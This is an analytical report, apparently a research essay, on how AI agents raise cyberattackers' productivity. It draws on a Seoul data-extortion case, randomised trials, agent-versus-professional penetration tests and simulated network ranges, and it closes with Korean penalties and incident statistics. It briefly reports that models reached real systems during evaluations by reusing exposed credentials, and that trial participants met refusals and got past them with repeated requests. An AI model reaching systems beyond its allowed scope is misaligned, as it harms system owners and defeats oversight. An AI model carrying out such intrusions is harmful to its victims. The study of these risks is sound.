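How much AI reduces an attacker's effort depends on the weakness being exploited. A simple program can try common passwords with less computing power than an agent, so AI probably helped little with the first step of the firewall attacks. It helped more afterwards, when the attacker needed software to sort the stolen settings and explore the networks.

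Fagerland describes a break-in in which the agents contributed more. They found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and came across a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported using a subtle flaw in the panel to take control of the server. A scanner would probably have missed that flaw, and few skilled people would spend a day looking for it at a company chosen almost at random.

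According to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude in spring 2026 to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and the attack worked on at least four sites.

Even cheap break-ins can lose money. At the Cairn user's figure of $50 each, the 60 break-ins from the period when A used AI would have cost about $3,000, many times what his group received. Nobody has published what A actually spent on AI.

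## Controlled tests of what AI adds to an attacker

Experiments have to supply the comparison missing from the police case and the field reports, because they let researchers decide who uses AI and what everyone attacks. Some researchers have given AI to only half of a group. Others have had AI agents and professional testers attack the same network, or had agents attack a simulated network without human help.

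### People with and without AI

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research institute RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that half of the 157 participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half worked without AI. Participants were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled at the start.

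The participants attempted three chains of security challenges. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, but each half of the trial had fewer than 80 people, at several levels of skill, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

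Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures may understate how much AI helped because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, their slow times would have made the AI group slower on average. Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests.

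RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour and that all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, people had up to eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the steps themselves.

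The follow-up changed both the models and how they were used, so it can't show which change mattered more. One model also built on another model's progress against a target, so at least one of the times may make a model look faster than it was. Even so, the gap is large. The impression the first study gives on its own, that AI gives an attacker little help, was out of date by the time RAND published it.

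The evidence on who gains most from AI is mixed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking competition with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The competition did not assign agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways. RAND's estimates, by contrast, tend to show larger gains for novices.

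How much AI adds may depend on the task. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes an experiment in reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its original code. With AI, novices understood programs as well as experts did. But AI was least useful for finding security flaws, where false alarms made people's results worse. A had three years of practice at telling real flaws from false alarms.

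### Agents and professionals on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. Like ARTEX, it has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models, and it also checks findings before submitting them. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

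Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and for the damage an attacker could do with it.

| Participant | Total score | Findings submitted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |

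The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the version with GPT-5 beat five. The top professional had studied the network from outside before the timed test began. Among ordinary agents, Codex beat only two professionals, and Claude Code refused the task.

The study's best-known figure, $18 an hour for an agent against $60 for a professional, is the cost of the version that finished in the middle. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a person. Dividing the cost of ten hours' work by the number of valid findings gives about $30 per finding for the cheaper version, $66 for the better one and $87 for the professionals. By that measure, AI was up to three times as economical, which is useful to a criminal but far less than sixteen times.

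The agents' mistakes matter as much for A's case as their scores. ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found in a system with a graphical control screen. But it got into an old server that the human testers gave up on when their browsers would not open its page. When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that the agent had more trouble recognising a promising flaw than exploiting one. An experienced tester could supply such hints.

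Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for proper statistical tests, and each agent's place in the table comes from a single run.

### Agents alone on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and counts how often a model completes them without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and around 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute estimated in its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, was the first model to do so.

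The institute published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and on 1 December it reported on a much harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
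| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices and lacks the weak route that the designers of The Last Ones left for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours and $50 reported in many headlines are from the single best run.

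OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off in these tests, so a member of the public would not get the same results. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break into one.

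Tests on websites produced lower scores. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) set six AI systems to attack realistic web applications and then move through internal networks. The best system, GPT-5.5 with Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal ones. More specific hints raised those figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. Specific directions also helped in Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which gave three models from 2025 ten challenges modelled on flaws in company networks. The models did well when the researchers pointed them at a specific task, and less well with a broader goal.

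Real software without planted flaws is harder still. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model found previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. The model still failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

All these results go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months when any one model is left out, but few of the tasks are long, so the trend for longer ones is less certain. At that pace, the leading models of August 2026, when A changed his methods, would have been able to handle tasks nearly six times as long as the leading models could a year earlier.

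It can also be hard to predict from a high test score how well a model will do elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at discovering flaws in practice, because companies using it had found many more but had also begun spending far more on the search. The Seoul figures have the same problem, since A may have changed other things besides his tools.

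### Which test comes closest to A

None of these experiments compares trained testers working with agents to those working without them. RAND's trial compared people with and without AI, but most of them weren't trained testers, and the AI tools were chatbots, not agents. The university study used trained testers, but they competed against the agents instead of using them. *AgentCyberRange* has the most suitable targets but no human attackers.

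RAND's follow-up is probably the best guide to A's new method, because it used an ordinary coding agent and targets with known kinds of weakness. The university study is the best guide to what his experience might have added. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of the strongest models say skilled people still have to direct the models and check the results. But many of those users were looking for unknown flaws in major software, and an AI attacking a golf course's booking site should need less supervision.

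A may have used a weaker model than the ones in these tests, since the FBI says most attackers' copies of ARTEX run on cheap Chinese models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. One downloadable model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly older model from the same family as those in RAND's follow-up. A gap like this would have slowed A down, but he could still have matched RAND's results.

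The weaker models would have been cheaper to use. A long attempt at one of the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Whether a sixteenfold rise is plausible

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separates the effect of AI into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm it does. A's pace depends on the second and third of these:

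break-ins per day = attempts per day × share of attempts that succeed

Even an agent that was worse at hacking than he was could raise his pace by making more attempts. His pace could rise sixteenfold with 16 times as many attempts at the same success rate, or with 32 times as many at half that rate.

The speedup measured in RAND's first trial is too small to account for the number of organisations A broke into. If A had worked 1.4 times faster than before, like RAND's technical participants, A would have broken into about five organisations during the AI phase, but police count about 60.

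Agents make the figure much easier to explain. If they succeeded against 16% of A's targets, the rate at which the best system solved web tasks in *AgentCyberRange*, he would have needed about 370 attempts, or eight to nine a day. At the Cairn user's success rate of one in twelve, he would have needed about 720, or 16 a day. The Cairn user averaged more than 50 a day, so one person could make either number of attempts. A benchmark task is a single flaw while a company may have several, and A's real success rate could have been higher or lower than both of these rates.

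The cost is plausible too. If each of 370 attempts used as much computing as a long run on the institute's networks, the total would be about $440 with DeepSeek or $17,000 with GLM-5.2. Most small websites should take far less work.

A sixteenfold rise is therefore believable for someone who moved from running a scanner by hand to running agents in parallel. The experiments do not show that agents caused the whole rise, because nobody has tested a professional over several weeks both with and without agents.

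### What the tests leave out

The most common criticism of these tests is that no one actively defends the target. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for an intruder. In the university study, the IT department knew about the test and allowed actions it would normally have blocked. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders because passive targets are now too easy for agents.

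Detection can help defenders even when an AI agent finds a way in. The AI Security Institute had several models look for weaknesses in a pre-release test version of one of its own systems. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, at a cost of under £150. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. But their monitoring flagged the repeated attempts, which might have given staff time to respond in a real attack.

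The lack of active defenders in these tests matters less for A's victims, since small academies and golf courses are unlikely to have them either. It would be a much bigger problem for anyone using these results to predict attacks on well-protected companies.

The experiments also leave out legal risk. The professionals at the university worked under a policy that protected them from prosecution, and they had to avoid damaging anything. A criminal can be more careless with his victims' systems, but he has to hide his location, move stolen data and keep his activities quiet. These tasks take time that no experiment has measured. Fear of arrest also keeps many capable people from trying, and a faster tool may not change their minds.

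Test participants do not choose their targets. In RAND's trial, someone who got stuck on a hard challenge failed it. A thief who gets stuck can move on to another company, so a test score may understate a tool's value to him. This is less likely for a spy who needs access to one particular ministry, because he cannot switch targets.

Every experiment also stops before anyone tries to make money. An attacker whose model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack may still end up with a customer list that nobody will pay to keep private. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), which appeared before most of these studies, pointed out that security researchers had spent years on technical threats that criminals never took up in practice. It recommended that evaluations consider how attackers work and what damage results.

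### Agreement and conflict with field reports

Investigators and experimenters agree most closely about speed and cost. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC blames freely available tools, especially ARTEX, and cheap, capable models. The agency says AI lets attackers work faster, more persistently and on a larger scale.

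The NCSC says none of the weaknesses in these attacks are new and that the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but a week later the AI Security Institute described models doing original security research and building their own tools. Both can be true, because most criminals do not have the newest model with its safeguards off, and they do not need original research while so many companies leave old flaws unrepaired. Some accidents during testing also suggest that attacks often don't need new techniques. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from four large AI companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

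Field reports on beginners conflict with RAND's first trial but fit its second study well. Anthropic found that, among people misusing its models, the share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. It also found that attackers no longer need to be among the most sophisticated to work through every stage of an attack. Anthropic uses its own scoring to decide who counts as high risk, and people who try and give up are unlikely to score highly. Trial results include failed attempts, which is one reason to expect them to be less dramatic.

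The timing is harder to reconcile. A model first finished The Last Ones in April, but by late September experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of software repairs. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. The NCSC announced its marked rise three weeks later, but that was a rise in attacks involving AI, some of which may have replaced attacks by older methods. Limited access probably explains much of the delay, since few people could use Mythos Preview in April and ARTEX did not appear until the end of July.

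## Korean law and official counts: charges, reporting duties and incident statistics

If A's case reaches trial, the court will have to decide whether he entered other people's computer systems without permission and threatened their owners, but not how much AI contributed.

### The charges and maximum penalties

최 reports that police suspect all seven people of extortion and of violating the Information and Communications Network Act, South Korea's main law on online services and network security. 何 reports that the charges against A also include attempted extortion. This fits the police figures, in which 37 of the 38 organisations that received demands did not pay.

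박 describes the Network Act offence as intrusion, which Article 48 covers. The table lists the maximum penalties as of the start of 2026.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion (Network Act, Article 48) | The person entered a network without the right to do so, or went beyond the access he had | Five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won |
| Extortion (Criminal Act, Article 350) | The person used a threat to make someone hand over money or another benefit | Ten years in prison or a fine of 20 million won |
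| Attempted extortion (Criminal Act, Article 352) | The person made such a threat, but the victim did not pay | The same, though the judge may reduce it |

Intrusion does not require theft, so A could be guilty of it even at a company where he copied nothing. Extortion can also involve a threat of something lawful. For example, a warning to a golf club that a leak will lead to a fine may be true and still be part of the crime if the purpose is to get money.

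When a Korean court convicts someone of several offences together, it can raise the heaviest maximum sentence by up to half, rather than adding the maximums together. That would give A a maximum of 15 years, whether the convictions covered two extorted companies or 38.

Using AI changes neither the elements of these offences nor the maximum penalties. It could still affect the sentence within those limits, because an attacker with agents can reach more victims and judges consider the scale of the harm. AI could also make intent harder to prove. If one of A's agents had got into a company he never chose, as another ARTEX user's agent did at WorkOS, prosecutors would have to show that he intended the break-in or accepted that it might happen. For the companies he did choose, his years as a penetration tester would make it hard for him to claim that he didn't know he needed permission.

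The government plans to seek heavier penalties for hackers from 2027, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 사이버 침해사고 31% 급증…"AI로 대규모 사이버 공격 가능"*. These penalties would not affect A, because Korean courts cannot apply a harsher new law to earlier conduct.

### What police have sent to prosecutors

The case that police referred on 23 October covers only the 15 organisations that had reported a break-in, out of about 90, and about 900,000 records, or 11% of the total. Prosecuting intrusion or extortion does not require a complaint from the victim, so police can still refer cases involving the other 75 or so organisations.

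A legal deadline probably explains why the police did not wait. Korean police can normally hold a suspect for ten days before they must hand him to prosecutors or release him. They arrested A on 15 October, so they had until about the 24th.

The largest thefts seem to be missing from this first case. One funeral-plan firm lost 1.22 million records by 何's account, more than the whole referral contains. The three insurance sellers together lost 3.22 million, so at least one of them must have lost more than a million. Unless police referred only part of what A took from the 15 organisations, neither firm can be among the 15, which means that at least two of the companies with the largest losses had not reported anything.

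A conviction on the first referral would therefore leave most of the police account untested in court. It might also provide little evidence about AI's role, since at least one of the 15 victims was targeted before A began using AI.

Neither police nor prosecutors appear to have announced an indictment, a trial date, added charges or further arrests by early December 2026. Prosecutors normally have ten days, extendable once by up to ten more, to indict a detained suspect or release him. If the October reform of the prosecution service kept those limits, prosecutors had to decide by about 11 November. Newspapers often don't cover an indictment in a case they have already reported, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that prosecutors released the suspect.

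The rest of the investigation could also move to another agency. Jhoo reports that police must immediately notify the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency when they judge a case to be a major crime, a category that includes cybercrime. Neither 최 nor 박 says whether Seoul police notified the agency.

### What a breached organisation must do

A company that discovers a break-in may have to report it under two laws. Both involve the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a government body that collects reports and helps victims. These were the rules at the start of 2026:

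| | Network Act | Personal Information Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Businesses that provide services online | Any organisation that handles personal data |
| Whom they must tell | The Science Ministry or KISA | The people affected and, in more serious cases, the privacy regulator or KISA |
| Deadline | 24 hours after learning of the incident | 72 hours after learning of the leak |
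| Maximum fine for not reporting | 30 million won (about $23,000) | 30 million won |

A leak counts as more serious under the second law if it affects at least 1,000 people, includes sensitive data or results from an outsider's illegal access. A golf club that takes bookings online would therefore normally have to report under both laws if it found that a hacker had copied its membership list, even if it had few members. A university might have only the second duty, because the first applies to commercial services.

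The government was tightening these rules, so the fines may have been higher by the autumn. *2026년 기업보안의 핵심 키워드는 '자율형 AI 대응'과 '이사회 책임 강화'* (February 2026), from the law firm Hwawoo, described the coming regulation as stronger than any before it.

Both deadlines start when the organisation learns of the breach, and many of A's victims may not have known. Of the 38 organisations that received demands, at most 15 reported, so at least 23 had good reason to suspect a theft and did not report it. As far as police know, the other 52 or so non-reporters received no demand. Some of them may have first learned of the breach from investigators, and their deadlines would have started then.

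The figure of 15 also seems to count reports to the police, which neither law requires. A company could have told KISA and its customers without telling the police. So it would be wrong to conclude that 75 organisations broke the law, although it would be surprising if none did.

### Why a firm might stay silent

A firm that knows about a leak has to weigh the cost of reporting it against the risk that the leak will come out anyway. For example, a golf club might expect a public leak to cost it 100 million won in penalties, lawsuits and lost members. If it reports the leak, it loses that amount for certain, but if it keeps quiet, it loses the money only if someone finds out, and then it also owes a 30 million won fine for not reporting.

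Silence is cheaper on average if

chance of discovery < cost of the leak ÷ (cost of the leak + fine for silence)

With these invented figures, the threshold is 100 ÷ 130, or 77%. A manager who thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody will find out would save money by breaking the law.

The group exploited this calculation by warning victims about fines and lawsuits. Its average demand was about 9.5 million won, less than a tenth of what the club in the example expects to lose. But a club that pays must still report the leak, and the thief now knows that the club is hiding it and can use that to demand more.

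Victims that kept quiet were also much more likely to be discovered than they might have guessed. To stay undiscovered, they needed every other victim to keep quiet too, and police never to find A's computer. A single complaint in June led to an investigation that eventually identified about 90 victims.

Reporting an attack can bring practical help. ETNews' *“랜섬웨어, 즉시 신고시 일사천리 지원”* (2026) describes two small manufacturers that reported ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. With KISA's help, both recovered all their files without paying. A victim of data extortion has less to gain from reporting, because KISA cannot undo the theft of data such as a customer list. It can still help find and close the attacker's entry point, which matters if other attackers are using the same tools.

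### Whether heavier fines help

Besides the fines for not reporting, an organisation can face a much larger penalty for the leak itself. Since 2023 the ordinary maximum under the Personal Information Protection Act has been 3% of revenue, so a golf club with annual revenue of 10 billion won could face a penalty of up to 300 million won. Hwawoo reports that the government announced a maximum of 10% for serious incidents, after a year of large breaches at telephone companies, online shops and financial firms.

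The case for heavier penalties is that companies spend too little on preventing leaks because customers bear much of the harm. Suppose the club could cut its chance of a leak from 10% to 2% by spending 50 million won on security. If a leak would cost the club 100 million won, the improvement would save it only 8 million on average, so a manager who considers only the club's finances would not buy it. If penalties raised that cost to a billion won, the average saving would be 80 million, and the improvement would be worth buying.

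The law also limits the unfairness of punishing a victim, because an organisation that took all the required precautions can avoid the penalty for a leak. The threat should therefore mainly worry organisations that did not. But a small academy may not know whether it qualifies for the exemption, and the extortionist has no reason to mention it.

The same billion-won fine gives the club more reason to hide a leak if one happens anyway. With the fine for not reporting still at 30 million won, the club would expect to save money by hiding the leak unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 97%. An extortionist could also demand more. This is the best argument against raising only the penalties for leaks, and it depends more on the gap between the two penalties than on the size of either. If hiding a leak also carried a billion-won fine, the threshold would fall to 50%.

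Heavier penalties for leaks therefore make most sense together with heavier penalties for concealment, or a large reduction for companies that report promptly. The government's plans partly address concealment. 서 reports that the amendment it will seek from 2027 would also increase the punishment for companies that destroy evidence of a break-in. This increase would not apply to a company that keeps its logs but tells nobody about the break-in.

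The Seoul case gives limited support to both sides. The threat of penalties persuaded few victims to pay, so existing fines gave the group little leverage. But those penalties had not persuaded the victims to protect their data well enough either, and most did not go to the police. Some small firms might not respond to any fine, because they have nobody who can judge whether their booking site is secure. Free testing might do more for their security than a larger penalty.

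### The 19.5% rise in reported incidents

On 30 July 2026 the Science Ministry announced that organisations had reported 1,236 cyber incidents to KISA in the first half of the year, 19.5% more than a year earlier. 서울신문's *생성형 AI 확산에 보안 ‘빨간불’…사이버 침해사고 19.5% 증가* (2026) adds that analysts saw security threats from the spread of generative AI as a new key factor. The OECD's *Generative AI Drives Surge in Cyberattacks in South Korea*, an AI-written database entry that does not represent the organisation's official views, goes further by claiming causation in its title.

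The breakdown by type of attack does not support that claim. The ministry said that the sharpest increases were in ransomware and in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops working. ThreatCluster's *DDoS and Ransomware Attacks Surge in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 373 DDoS attacks, up 56.7%, which implies about 238 a year earlier. Ransomware reports rose by 63 to 145, according to the ETNews report *랜섬웨어 경보…상반기 사고 80% 폭증* (박, 2026). The total for the first half of 2025 was 1,034, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2025). The remaining row was calculated by subtraction.

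| Type of incident | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | About 238 | 373 | +135 |
| Ransomware | 82 | 145 | +63 |
| Everything else, including other break-ins to servers | About 714 | 718 | +4 |
| Total | 1,034 | 1,236 | +202 |

DDoS attacks and ransomware account for 98% of the increase. A is accused of copying data from servers without encrypting files or flooding websites, so his alleged crimes belong under server break-ins, which hardly increased. Server break-ins are usually the largest category and made up 44.2% of all reported incidents in 2025, according to Ten News' *Cybersecurity breaches up 26 pc in S. Korea in 2025*.

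AI may have contributed to the other two categories, for instance by helping criminals write ransomware, but the published totals do not count attacks that used AI separately. ThreatCluster lists the misuse of generative AI among five main threats. Another is DDoS attacks by international activists, which would explain part of the increase without AI. ARTEX cannot have contributed to the increase, because its developer did not release it until 26 July.

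Changes in reporting also affect the total. MLex's *South Korea sees sharp rise in cyber-breach reports* (2026) notes that the 1,236 reports were 8.4% fewer than in the second half of 2025. That half-year set a record after breaches at the three largest telecommunications companies made businesses more aware of incident reporting. Whether reports rose or fell in early 2026 therefore depends on the earlier period used for comparison.

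### The faster rise after June

Reports increased much faster in the second half of 2026. The Science Ministry document that Seo obtained lists 1,830 incidents by the end of August, 328 in September and 429 in October. The earlier monthly averages are calculated by subtracting the first-half total from the August figure.

| Period in 2026 | Reported incidents per month |
|---|---|
| January to June | 206 |
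| July and August | 297 |
| September | 328 |
| October | 429 |

From July to October, organisations reported 1,351 incidents, 44% more than in the same four months of 2025. This increase is easier to connect with AI because it coincides with the release of ARTEX and the attacks on the banks, but reports had already jumped by July and August, when few people were using ARTEX. In October, news of the bank attacks may also have prompted more companies to check their systems and report what they found, as the telecommunications breaches apparently did a year earlier.

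The ministry argues that AI reduces the time and money an attacker needs, which agrees with the forensic reports and the tests. It has less evidence about particular incidents. It only presumes that the attacker who targeted the 16 financial companies used AI for large-scale automated attacks, although CrowdStrike's findings make this reasonable. Even if all 16 companies reported an incident in September or October, they would account for about 2% of the reports in those two months.

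### What missing reports do to the count

The Seoul case shows how much unreported breaches can lower the national count. Of the 60 or so organisations that A allegedly broke into during his AI phase, at least 45 had not reported to the police. If they had not told KISA either, counting them would raise the national total for September and October by 6%, from 757 to about 802.

A small change in the share of victims who report can also look like a change in crime. Suppose hackers steal data from 600 companies in each of two half-years, and one in six victims reports in the first period and one in five in the second. The count rises from 100 to 120 although the number of attacks stays the same. That 20% increase is about the size of the rise the ministry announced in July.

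Multiplying the national total by six would be a poor correction, because under-reporting probably varies by type of attack. Companies probably learn of most DDoS and ransomware attacks, since customers notice when a website stops working and employees notice when they can't open their files. Even so, ETNews' editorial *랜섬웨어 창궐, 선제 대응체계 시급하다* (2026) argues that the true number of ransomware attacks is probably much higher than reported, because many victims do not want to reveal the damage or the threats. A thief who copies a customer list leaves everything working, so under-reporting is likely to be worst for the kind of crime that police attribute to A.

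A count of attempts instead of incidents may rise steeply even if no more attempts succeed, because an automated tool can make thousands in a day. The Korea Times' *Nearly 100,000 cyberattacks hit foreign ministry, affiliates in 6 months* (2026) reports that attacks on the ministry and its agencies nearly tripled in the first half of 2026. The total of nearly 100,000 is about 80 times the number of incidents that organisations nationwide reported to KISA in the same period.

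Police could provide a better check on the official figures because they have a list of about 90 organisations that they believe A broke into, whether or not the victims noticed. KISA could compare that list with the reports it received and work out what share of the victims reported, how long they took and whether the share changed after A began using AI. One attacker's victims are not a representative sample, but even a rough reporting rate would be useful for thefts that leave no visible damage.
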